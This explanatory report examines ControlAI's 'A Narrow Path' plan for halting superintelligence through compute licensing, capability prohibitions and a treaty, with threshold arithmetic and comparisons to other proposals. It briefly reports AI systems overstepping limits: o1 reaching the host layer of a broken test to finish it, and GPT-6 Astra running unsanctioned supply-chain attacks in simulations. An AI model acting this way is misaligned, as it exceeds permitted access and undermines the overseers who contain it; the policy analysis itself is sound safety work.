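# A Narrow Path: ControlAI's phased plan for compute limits, licensing and an international treaty on AI

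## What the plan proposes and where it came from

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan to prevent the development of superintelligence, here meaning AI that exceeds human ability across general tasks. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building such systems, published the plan in early October 2024. In the first phase, ControlAI wants states to prohibit certain AI capabilities, license large training runs and data centres, and bind one another by treaty, so that nobody builds superintelligence for at least 20 years. The second phase would keep that arrangement from collapsing, and the third would develop a science of AI that people can control.

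Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI. Wood (2024) calls him the plan's lead author in *The Narrow Path*, a write-up of a webinar Wood chaired on the plan. Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) announced the plan in *A Narrow Path*, posted on 7 October on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The username davekasten evidently belongs to David Kasten, who signed ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission to the US government. According to that submission, ControlAI had earlier written recommendations for the AI summit at Bletchley Park, criticised the draft EU AI Act and campaigned against deepfakes. In Britain ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee, and in the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a class of non-profit that may lobby.

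The announcement presents the plan as an answer to this question: assuming that AI could cause human extinction, what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, with states coordinating and no single power imposing its will? Miotti and colleagues wrote that they had found no other plan that tried to cover the whole problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed a growing number of proposals for treaties, but a treaty is only one part of what ControlAI set out to design.

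A Narrow Path rests on the premise that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than humans, and that building it anyway would put the human species at risk. ControlAI mostly assumes this, and the introduction offers little to persuade a sceptic. The footnote for the claim that people can already create AI to rival humanity cites a magazine article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test, and the estimate that superintelligence might cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars has no source.

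Miotti argued the point at more length later that month in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said developers know from experience that more computing power produces a more capable model, but they cannot predict which abilities will appear at which size because they have no theory of intelligence and no unit for measuring it. He also does not think present training methods will keep working. Developers reward a model for answers people like and penalise it for those they dislike, which reveals little about what the model has learned or how it will act in new situations.

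This is a decent case that we are ignorant. Miotti presents the further step, from "we cannot control it" to "it would probably kill us", as his belief, and he concedes that others doubt it. Readers have little reason to accept a 20-year prohibition unless they accept that step, after which they can ask whether the measures would work.

### Why 20 years, and what happens in them

Miotti calls the 20-year figure a "forcing function". Policy people tend to propose things that help "on the margin", but with a specific number they have to check whether anyone could still build superintelligence within 20 years if every measure were in force. He compares this to working through a proof. The choice of 20 years rests on a rough judgement about governments. New international institutions and a new science take a long time, plans overrun, and he thinks people who have built institutions are more likely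 to find 20 years too short than too long.

The 20-year period also exceeds ControlAI's estimate of when superintelligence could arrive without intervention, which was three to 15 years from 2024. The lower end came from statements like those of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the upper end from a guess at how long progress would take if the current approach of building ever larger models slowed down. The 20 years are therefore a standard for judging the measures, not a forecast of when control will be solved, and Miotti's reasoning doesn't imply that superintelligence would be safe after that.

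**Phase 0, Safety**, aims to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Individual countries would act first, and immediately, by passing laws and setting up regulators. They would license the largest training runs and data centres and enforce four safety conditions: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs breaking out of the environment they run in, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence. Miotti wants strong national rules in all the major AI powers. The next phase is meant to stabilise these defences, so they have to exist first.

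In **Phase 1, Stability**, states would jointly build an international oversight system that benefits every member and survives rivalry between them. Without it, national prohibitions could collapse if one government suspects another of cheating, or if a company or armed group secretly trains a dangerous system. This phase also includes GUARD, a joint international AI research project. Before the next phase begins, the world needs ways to stop rogue developers and keep the leading AI powers out of an arms race.

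**Phase 2, Flourishing**, begins once both earlier phases are in place. Miotti and colleagues want researchers to develop a science of measuring intelligence, which they call "metrology", and engineering methods that make a system safe by design. Miotti compares this to temperature, which people felt for millennia before anyone built a scale for it, and which became predictable afterwards. This work would produce what he calls transformative AI, meaning systems that are powerful enough to change the economy and speed up science but are still tools. In the interview, he says explicitly that he does not mean superintelligence.

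How strictly the phases follow one another is open to interpretation. A member of Wood's audience worried that if governments waited until Phase 1 to address the concentration of power, one or two states or people might already have entrenched themselves. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust and sat on the panel, replied that he was not sure the plan ruled out overlap. He thought diplomats could begin on Phase 1 early, so long as halting development came first. That reading seems sensible, given how long Miotti expects agreement to take.

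Most AI would continue throughout the plan, which stops far short of a general halt to the technology. Miotti expects education and work to look completely different within five to ten years even without superintelligence, and says that at current rates machines will come to do most labour.

The plan would require somebody to have authority over what every developer on Earth may build, and the interviewer, Gus Docker, pointed out that some people would fear that authority more than superintelligence. Miotti answered that nobody is allowed to build a nuclear weapon in their back garden and few people call that tyranny, though he granted that security requires some sacrifice. The comparison supports his case only if AI also depends on a scarce, bulky ingredient that inspectors can find, as nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. ControlAI proposes treating computing power as that ingredient.

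### Compute, and the rules that refer to it

"Compute" is the field's word for the processing power that goes into training or running AI models. It comes in two measures that are easy to mix up, since their abbreviations differ by one letter. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Computing speed is the number of operations a chip or data centre can perform each second, in FLOP/s. Multiply speed by time and the result is the total:

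training compute = computing speed actually achieved × training time in seconds

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day if it runs continuously.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or a computing speed, above which a rule applies. The rules can differ in strictness, as they might for farmers drawing water from a river. The council might require anyone who takes more than 10,000 litres in a summer to record the amount in a register. This is a reporting threshold, and it doesn't limit how much anyone takes. Under a licensing threshold, anyone who wants more than 100,000 litres might need permission beforehand, which the council could refuse. A cap might forbid everyone to take more than a million litres, whatever their reasons. The council could also limit the size of pumps, in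 litres per second, because an inspector can see a large pump before any water is taken. Rules on computing speed serve the same purpose for data centres.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, sorts thresholds a little more coarsely. It calls a threshold "strict" if an activity is prohibited above it and "regulated" if crossing it triggers licensing or monitoring. The difference between a cap and a licence matters here because ControlAI has proposed both.

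Compute thresholds become outdated as training runs grow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. That is about 4.5 times a year, so a cap set at ten times the largest training run of the day would start to limit new runs after about eighteen months. Miotti had built his earlier proposals around a cap of this kind.

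### The 2023 papers

Much of the 2024 plan goes back to work that Miotti did in 2023, partly with Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher. *Taking control* (Miotti 2025), a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, is the fullest statement of that work (the current copy bears a later date). It argued against the voluntary "responsible scaling policies" that AI companies had begun to publish, in which they undertook to test models for dangerous abilities as the models grew. Miotti objected that these policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a company could keep going until somebody showed its model to be dangerous. Miotti also objected that the companies wrote the rules, judged their own compliance and could suspend the rules themselves.

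In their place he wanted a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which he had proposed with two co-authors in a separate paper that year. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at or above the human level across most intellectual tasks. Only MAGIC would be allowed to develop it, in a closed facility with an isolated network and security clearances. MAGIC would also oversee two thresholds. Above the higher one, the "moratorium threshold", nobody outside MAGIC could train a model. Between the two, a developer would first have to convince a regulator with positive evidence that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. MAGIC would have no authority below the lower threshold, where Miotti placed the great majority of AI work.

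He set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT". A thousand of the chips described above, running flat out, would reach it in under twelve days. His reasons were that machines already matched old estimates of the brain's processing power, that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and that several experts expected AGI within years. Those are reasons to set a cap low and soon. They do not single out 10²⁴ over a figure ten times larger or smaller, and Miotti left later adjustments to MAGIC. (The paper also gets the two possible errors backwards, warning that a cap set "too low" would let AGI through. A low cap blocks harmless work; the high one lets the dangerous run go ahead.)

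For the middle tier, Miotti listed things a developer might have to provide, including a convincing case that the model cannot deceive people on its own and evidence that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. He admitted that experts do not know how to show affirmatively that a model is safe. Until they do, a regulator who took the requirement seriously would have to turn applicants away, so the licence would work as a second, lower cap.

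Miotti and Wasil drafted a treaty for the cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowing principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Taking control* proposed that one leading country impose a national cap and build a "kill switch", meaning the staff, contacts and legal powers to halt a training run or withdraw a model quickly, with regular drills. Governments would see the treaty six months after the summit, and most major AI powers would sign it within twelve. *A Narrow Path* appeared eleven months after the summit, and by then no country had adopted the cap.

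ControlAI kept much of this in its 2024 plan, which still has tiers of compute, puts the burden of proof on the developer, and introduces national law before international institutions. The plan also keeps a joint research project, GUARD, but delays it until the second stage. In 2023, MAGIC was central and would both enforce the cap and do the research that would one day justify building AGI. The 2024 plan instead starts with a prohibition that national regulators enforce. The 20-year standard is also new.

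The larger change is that the plan relies less on compute. Miotti knew in 2023 that better algorithms make a given amount of compute go further, and he proposed letting MAGIC revise the threshold in response. By the Future of Life Institute interview, he was calling compute the best proxy available but warning against relying on it alone. He pointed out that developers had obtained much better models from the same compute simply by rebalancing model size against training data. He also noted that OpenAI had just released a model that got much of its performance from extra computation while answering, which a limit on training compute does not count. The plan's four safety conditions therefore refer to what a system can do or what people use it for, whatever its size.

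The proposed compute thresholds have risen since 2023, when Miotti called for a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. In its March 2025 submission, ControlAI proposed licensing runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and *How to Catch a GPU* credits Miotti with a proposal to ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP.

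## The capabilities the plan would prohibit

The four safety conditions apply to AI systems of every size, including those too small to need a licence. ControlAI's central aim is to limit general intelligence so that no AI reaches a superhuman level at general tasks. The other three conditions keep developers from getting round that limit. An AI that improves AIs could exceed the limit before any regulator could react, and nobody could enforce it on an AI that breaks out of its environment. Nobody knows how close an unbounded AI already is to the limit.

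ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief that followed the plan, proposes giving a national regulator the power to enforce all four as outright prohibitions. It also presents them as a way for governments to keep the promise they made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to identify the AI risks they consider unacceptable.

### The limit on general intelligence

Developers could reach superintelligence just by building more capable general systems until one exceeds people at most tasks, and they might not notice when it happens. ControlAI uses compute as a proxy for general intelligence, which misses very capable models trained with little compute and better algorithms. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti described a test meant to catch these models. Testers would compare a model with remote workers, and if the model did better, the regulator would treat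 it as though it had crossed a compute threshold.

Remote workers are a sensible comparison because they do their whole job through a computer, as an AI would. Docker, the interviewer, thought freelance marketplaces might supply the figures on their own once AI systems began to win contracts from people. Miotti wanted governments to build a formal benchmark with economists' help, and he expected the first attempts to be poor.

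The test sets the limit at about human level, which is lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Miotti reasons that humans can do AI research, so an AI with a human's general competence could do it too, much faster, and more powerful systems would soon follow. An AI that outperformed remote employees across ordinary office work would therefore exceed the limit. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, would be well within it because it is superhuman at that one task and can do nothing else.

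Such a limit could also deprive people of help with other dangers, such as climate change. In *The Narrow Path questions and answers* (2024), Wood, answering as DW, hoped that narrow AI could provide that help. AlphaFold supports his view for problems that come down to one well-defined prediction, but much of climate policy isn't that kind of problem.

### No AIs improving AIs

ControlAI's reason for this condition, quoted in Zvi's newsletter *AI #84* the week the plan was released, is that any restriction on general intelligence will fail if machines can improve themselves or each other "at machine speed". People already understand very little of what goes on inside current models. If each model built the next, people would have less time to study each one, and the models would be harder to study. Miotti says this could end in an intelligence explosion that nobody can follow, let alone stop.

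The plan would bar any AI from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". To exempt ordinary software, ControlAI coined the term "found systems" for AI that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing it. A chatbot's engineers write a training program, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. Those numbers determine what the model can do, and no person chose them. ControlAI wants to stop found systems from improving found systems. People could still improve AI, and handwritten code could still optimise other handwritten code.

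Miotti's clear example of a forbidden case is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. A language model that trained itself by adjusting its own parameters would also break the rule. An AI company may use AI to transcribe its development meetings, correct typos in code, or write trivial functions. Miotti also said that the rule does not cover AI used in chip design. This exemption is notable because better chips also speed up AI development, although the plan's other rules count the computing power they add.

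Docker asked about a case in between, in which an OpenAI researcher has a language model write code and then uses that code to improve OpenAI's models. Miotti said such cases fall on a spectrum, with the danger growing as a company hands more of the work to AI, and he would leave the hard cases to the courts. Companies would meanwhile need internal protocols against recursive self-improvement and would have to teach employees that it is dangerous.

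### No breaking out

The plan would also prohibit breakout. Any restriction on what an AI may do depends on the AI staying where its developers put it, and Miotti compares a system that can leave to a prisoner who can open the cell door. Under the broad wording in ControlAI's brief, AI systems must not be able to escape their designated environments or reach external systems or networks. Even authorised access is prohibited if the regulator judges its extent "unsafe by design". An assistant that can read its owner's calendar would presumably be allowed, but one with unrestricted access to a bank's network might not be, even if the bank had agreed to it.

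Miotti's example of a violation comes from OpenAI's tests of o1, a model it released in September 2024. The testers gave o1 a computer security challenge that could not be solved as intended because it was broken. o1 gained access to the software layer that hosted the challenge, started a new environment there and completed the task. It crossed one of several boundaries but never left the server, and people dispute whether that counts as breaking out. Miotti would have outside inspectors decide such questions.

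The company would have to show that it was not building such a system on purpose. If it discovered that a system had the ability anyway, it would have to remove or constrain that ability. If it could do neither, Miotti says, the system "shouldn't be around".

Docker doubted that a law was needed, since no company wants its own model to escape. Miotti replied that companies also have a short-term reason to give their systems wide access, because a system with access to everything is more useful. He added that everyone has an incentive not to go extinct, yet companies that acknowledge the risk are building these systems anyway.

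The word "capable" is difficult to apply, though, because whether a model can break out depends as much on its environment as on the model. Zvi wrote in 2024 that existing AIs were already on the verge of escaping from sufficiently unprotected environments, and that many people would set them free deliberately. A regulator would therefore have to inspect both the model and every environment where someone runs it.

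### Unbounded AIs and the safety justification

Miotti takes the idea of a bound from engineering. Engineers calculate how much traffic a bridge can bear before building it, whereas AI developers train a model and then find out what it can do. Sometimes they are still discovering new abilities a year after release. Under this condition, a developer would have to be able to say before deployment what a system will and won't do.

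The developer makes this argument in a document called the safety justification, or safety case. ControlAI defines an unbounded AI as one that has no safety case, so the term describes what people know about a system, not how powerful it is. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, uses the word in nearly the same way, for AI whose developers cannot justify any upper limit on its capabilities that would rule out catastrophe. A fairly weak model is unbounded in this sense if nobody has analysed it, and a strong one may be bounded if there is a good argument for its safety. The regulator never has to prove that a system is dangerous, just as a building inspector can close a bridge that has no load calculations without proving that it would fall.

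A developer would have to address each "capability of concern", meaning any capability that the authorities consider dangerous or that national law forbids. Miotti's examples are helping people develop biological weapons and giving out classified information about nuclear weapons. The developer would submit its case to the national regulator and could choose how to make it.

This is fairly easy for narrow systems. For example, the developer of a model that scans medical images for cancer can be confident that the model will not hack anything or improve itself, because it was trained only on such images, can only output text, and cannot run code. AlphaFold passes for similar reasons.

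Docker suggested that "unbounded" was another word for "general". Miotti disagreed, because he thinks developers could in principle bound a general system, though none has done so. For instance, a developer might show that a model could not discuss chemistry because it had never seen any chemical data. Miotti added that the model must also not have worked out the chemistry from the rest of its training data. This second condition is the hard part, because the developer has to prove that knowledge is absent from a model whose internal workings nobody can read.

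*Safety Cases* (2024) describes a full argument, in which developers specify the outcomes they consider unacceptable, divide the AI and its surroundings into subsystems, and argue that no subsystem is likely to cause such an outcome. They then make the same argument about possible interactions between subsystems. A flow chart connects each claim to its support, and developers may attach probabilities to the claims and combine them to estimate the total risk.

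The arguments available to them come in four kinds, and for a powerful general model each runs into trouble:

- **Inability**: the model cannot cause the harm. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but if they find none, the testers may just not have known how to bring it out.
- **Control**: the model could cause the harm, but the measures around it would prevent this. The case is then only as good as the containment, which returns the developer to the problem of breakout.
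- **Trustworthiness**: the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. Miotti's complaint about present training methods is precisely that they reveal little about how a model will behave in new situations.
- **Deference**: other AIs, which people have reason to trust, judge the model to be safe. Somebody would first have to justify trusting those.

Present methods can therefore produce a convincing case for a cancer scanner but not for a leading general model. *Bounded AI might be viable* is more hopeful. It notes that a model can be strong at some tasks and weak at others, as when o1 could answer PhD-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly. Developers might use this unevenness to build systems that are very good in one domain and too weak elsewhere to be dangerous. But the evidence is from early 2025, and being bad at noughts and crosses doesn't make a model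 less dangerous. The post also warns that a model's abilities can grow when someone connects it to tools or builds it into an agent, so a case that covers only the model would be of little use.

ControlAI has not made clear when a developer must present the case. Miotti spoke of the time before deployment, while the brief says that unbounded systems should not be "developed or deployed". *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the European think tank CFG, offers a reason to require the case before development. It argues that safety tests lose their relevance once a capable agent meets situations its testers never tried, and that states should step in before anyone develops a dangerous system. However, Miotti's main argument for the plan is that nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. If he is right, no developer of a large general model could present the case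 that early, and the requirement would amount to a ban on such models until the science improves.

### The dispute over AIs improving AIs

Given this, it is odd that the early objections concentrated on a different condition, "no AIs improving AIs". starship006 (2024), a pseudonymous blogger, thought this condition so extreme that policymakers would take the whole plan less seriously, and doubted that it belonged in any safety plan. The blogger called the conditions on breakout and unbounded AIs reasonable, and the limit on general intelligence potentially reasonable.

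The post is dated the day before ControlAI's announcement, and the blogger describes its views as "semi-weakly held". The blogger asks what this condition adds to the other three and finds two extra threats that it addresses. One is an accident in which AI progress suddenly accelerates and produces a dangerous model that nobody meant to build. The other is a malicious developer who uses AI to build such a model faster. The blogger calls the importance and likelihood of the accident controversial, and thinks other measures would deal better with the malicious developer.

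The blogger objects mainly to the word "major". Much of AI research consists of tuning hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run, and the blogger would count a function that searches for good settings as trivial, but ControlAI might not. Many programmers also have an AI write the first version of a new function, which they then edit. They could often have written it themselves more slowly, and it is unclear how much time the AI must save before its contribution is major. The blogger expects any threshold to be either too strict to implement or too weak to matter. Laboratories would also push against the rule as hard as they could, because it hinders research, their basic function.

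The blogger instead wants plans with a moderate "safety tax", the burden that safety measures add to AI development. These plans would centre on control evaluations, which test whether a developer could keep a model in check even if it tried to get round its safeguards.

The blogger repeated the complaint in the comments on the announcement by Miotti and colleagues. ControlAI replied that the term "found systems" answered it, because the rule would affect only a very small subset of AI activities and leave most harmless software alone. A commenter then asked whether the definition covered nearly every useful AI system of the day, including ChatGPT, which would mean the rule was still onerous. The exchange ends there, and the commenter was right. The definition does exclude ordinary software, but every leading language model is a found system, and the definition doesn't help decide when one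 of them has played a major role.

The case for less burdensome alternatives is weaker. Control evaluations check whether people can restrain a given model. They don't slow the arrival of the next one, and ControlAI fears that the next ones will come too fast for anyone to evaluate. If an intelligence explosion is a real possibility, control evaluations do not replace the condition. So the disagreement is mostly about how likely such an explosion is, which the blogger calls controversial without arguing the point.

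*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor that humans have, which makes self-improvement less likely than most people assume. Salib concludes that regulators should concentrate on other risks from AI. His argument may hold for an AI that decides for itself whether to self-improve. But Miotti wants to prevent GPT-4 from helping to build GPT-5, which requires only a company's decision, and companies have plainly not been afraid to make it.

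*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a later paper by two researchers at Meta, draws the line in a different place. It separates AI that improves itself autonomously from AI that does research together with people, and recommends the latter as both safer and easier to achieve. The plan's rule would forbid both, since a research partner surely has a major role. ControlAI's brief is ambiguous on this point. Its detailed list bars AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems at all, but its summary of the regulator's mandate prohibits only "autonomous self-improvement", and a laboratory's lawyers would argue that the narrower wording applies.

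IFP, an American think tank, proposed in 2026 that governments specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or into making existing AI more widely useful. This would cost much less than a ban, but someone would still have to choose the thresholds.

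Willison (2026), a software developer, proposes a rule that avoids them: the laboratory with the best model must not use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else may. He claims that the frontier then cannot advance. But the second-place laboratory could use the leader's model to build a better one. The two would then swap roles, and the former leader could do the same.

None of these lines is generally accepted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* started from the observation that people broadly agree self-improving AI is a security risk but have no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

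### The conditions in 2026

Miotti said in his interview that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers. In September 2026, Willison complained that Anthropic, which he considered the top laboratory, was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier AI research. He also noticed that OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher had risen sharply in late July, and guessed that its staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

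Spending is a crude measure because it doesn't show how much of the research the models did or who had the ideas. Still, using a laboratory's best model for frontier research is much closer to Miotti's example of what would be forbidden, GPT-4 helping to build GPT-5, than to having an assistant correct typos.

The blogger's point about the vague boundary still holds for a single programmer using a coding assistant. The point about resistance grows stronger with time, because a laboratory would lose more under the condition as it came to rely more on AI for its research.

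There is newer evidence on breakout than o1's test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. The simulations do not show how often Astra would carry out such attacks in ordinary use.

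ControlAI's condition concerns what a system can do, though, so a regulator could enforce it before any real intrusion occurred. OpenAI would have to show that Astra could not carry out such attacks outside a simulation, or constrain it until it couldn't. If OpenAI could do neither, it would have to withdraw the model.

To comply with the ban on AIs improving AIs, Anthropic would have to stop using its best model for frontier AI research, and OpenAI's researchers would have to give up all but trivial help from AI. Both companies could still use AI to transcribe meetings and correct typos. The ban on unbounded AIs would go further, since the brief makes no exception for products already on sale. A company would have to stop offering its general-purpose models until it produced a safety case that convinced the regulator.

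## The compute thresholds and what they would catch

Developers can test a model for general intelligence only once it exists, which is too late if it turns out to be superintelligent, but they can work out the compute of a training run in advance. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives this as the reason for limiting compute even though capability is what matters. The post explains how MIRI's staff chose the thresholds for their draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

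Compute is also easier to police than the other ingredients of AI. The first technical argument for monitoring compute in the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) is that frontier AI requires it. The chips come from a concentrated supply chain, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find a hall full of chips, governments can keep chips from a buyer, and both can count operations, none of which is possible with an idea for an algorithm.

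The weak point of the thresholds is the link between compute and ability. A language model's "loss", roughly how badly it predicts the next word, falls so regularly as training compute rises that companies use small experiments to forecast how well large models will perform. But MIRI points out that nobody knows what loss corresponds to an ability such as doing AI research unaided, and that the curves hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same. Nobody can therefore calculate how much compute superintelligence would take, so every threshold is a guess.

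ControlAI considered measures other than compute. According to Scholefield and colleagues' account of the 2024 plan, Miotti and his co-authors preferred compute to a count of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, because the two rise together and compute is easier to monitor. They seemed more hopeful about measuring training data, and left the options to later work. ControlAI's brief on a national regulator adds "general intelligence benchmarks" to the compute thresholds but names no benchmark and gives no score, so Miotti's comparison with remote workers is the only concrete candidate. PauseAI, a campaign group, includes any model likely to exceed GPT-4 in its own threshold, but admits that capabilities are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce.

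Until someone builds a usable benchmark, thresholds have to be based mainly on compute, and experts disagree about how much compute thresholds can achieve. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. They generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but were divided on what role training compute should play. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives training compute a modest role, as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny.

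### Two licences and no cap

ControlAI's brief sets two compute thresholds, both for licensing. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a data centre or cloud provider would need a compute licence to operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A licensed developer could train a model of any size, provided it did not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, and ControlAI attaches no compute figure to that prohibition. The 2024 announcement by Miotti and colleagues gives no FLOP figures. If the ban above 10²⁷ FLOP that *How to Catch a GPU* attributes to Miotti also applied, it would take effect at a hundred times the training licence threshold.

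The two thresholds are far apart in strictness. A data centre exactly at the compute threshold, running flat out, would reach the training threshold after

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁷ FLOP/s = 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years.

Chips seldom run at full speed because they wait for data and for one another. At 40% utilization, a cluster rated at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would take about 7.9 years to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, and the model would be obsolete by then. Only about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, are needed to reach 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A cluster of 200,000 H100s at 40% utilization passes 10²⁵ FLOP in about 35 hours.

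ControlAI would therefore require licences even for data centres that could not complete a licensable training run in a useful time on their own. This margin is sensible because developers can combine data centres. Ten of them, each just under the compute threshold and running at 40%, would together reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine and a half months if the connections between them were fast enough. The developer would need a training licence, but none of the ten hosts would need a licence.

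ControlAI's brief does not say which numerical precision to use when counting operations towards the compute threshold, an omission that would matter in court. An H100 chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and far fewer 32-bit ones. Around 50 chips might therefore cross the threshold on one way of counting, while several hundred might stay below it on another. Miotti's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, settled this by defining FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers now train mostly at lower precision. The brief also does not restrict the compute licence to AI, so as written a supercomputer for weather forecasting might need one.

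### Which models are above the training threshold

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, and xAI has not published Grok 3's. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice ControlAI's threshold. They put Grok 3, from early 2025, at several times 10²⁶ FLOP, more than thirty times the threshold. That is plausible given xAI's resources, since 100,000 H100s at 40% use perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days. The leading closed models of 2026 are harder to place because their developers do not publish the figures. But a company training on 200,000 chips passes the threshold on the second day, so it would be surprising if any of these models were below it.

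Some strong models fall below the threshold for a training licence, however. MIRI puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, and calls both near-frontier. DeepSeek released R1 less than two years after GPT-4. R1 used about a fifth of GPT-4's estimated compute and was much better at mathematics. The four safety conditions would still apply to R1, but no regulator would have examined it before training.

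So the threshold would catch the companies with the largest clusters and let through a capable developer that used a smaller one well.

### Other proposals' numbers

ControlAI's plan would make it illegal to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP without permission. The EU AI Act uses the same threshold to classify general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk", which gives their developers extra duties but doesn't require them to get permission before training.

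The table compares these numbers with those in other laws and proposals. Tolga Bilge, who co-wrote the plan, has also drafted a separate treaty that would allow only a single international laboratory to carry out large training runs and would ban even larger runs for everyone. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* for one hard limit on training compute and another on the speed at which an AI may run. The last column shows how long 1,000 H100s would take to reach each training threshold at 40% use, or how many H100s at full capacity would reach each speed threshold.

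| Law or proposal | Threshold | Legal effect | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty, 2023 | 10²¹ FLOP | Regulation | 42 minutes |
| | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 29 days |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring | 7 hours |
| | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 29 days |
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ FLOP | Joint laboratory only | 3 days |
| | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban | 2 years |
| ControlAI's brief | 10²⁵ FLOP | Training licence | 9.5 months |
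| | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Compute licence | 100 chips |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties | 9.5 months |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reporting | 8 years |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency duties | 8 years |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban on training | 79 years |
| | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Ban on running faster | 100,000 chips |

Most of the proposed treaties have lower thresholds than the laws. A commenter on MIRI's post suggested that legislators had chosen theirs for political feasibility rather than on the basis of a safety analysis, and MIRI's staff replied that they had tried to supply that analysis. They argue mostly from uncertainty. A threshold that is too low gives up useful AI, but one that is too high could be very dangerous, and nobody knows at what level the danger begins. Companies already say they cannot rule out that their models give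 novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and AI shows signs of speeding up AI research. MIRI therefore set its ban to start below the frontier, at a level where a training run costs around a million dollars, although it does not consider today's frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense.

ControlAI shares nearly all of these premises but doesn't explain why its training threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's and triggers a licence requirement instead of a ban. Its threshold is the familiar EU figure, which may well be easier to get through a parliament. But anyone who believes that a model's abilities are unpredictable before training should prefer the lower threshold on safety grounds. ControlAI can reply that its four safety conditions also apply below the threshold, but a regulator would then have to find the dangerous small models without using training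 compute to identify them.

MIRI openly accepts that its choice makes enforcement harder. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000. MIRI's agreement would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, though MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot reliably detect clusters as small as 16. MIRI is somewhat reassured that 16 chips would need 730 days to reach the banned level of compute, even if they never idled. At 40% use, they would need about five years.

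Aguirre's limit is a hundred times ControlAI's training threshold, but it forbids any training run above it. A cluster of 200,000 H100s at 40% utilization would take about 145 days to reach it. By the estimates above, GPT-4 and Grok 3 would both have been legal under his limit. It would mainly stop their larger successors.

### How a fixed threshold decays

All of these numbers measure effort, and better algorithms and data let developers get the same result with less of it. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run that today needs *R* times the threshold will fit under it after

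years = log *R* ÷ log *g*.

A model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP to train today uses a hundred times ControlAI's training threshold. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer could train an equally capable model without a licence in about 4.2 years. If it improves sixfold each year, that would take about 2.6 years. For a model that starts at twice the threshold, as GPT-4 did, it would take less than eight months at the threefold rate.

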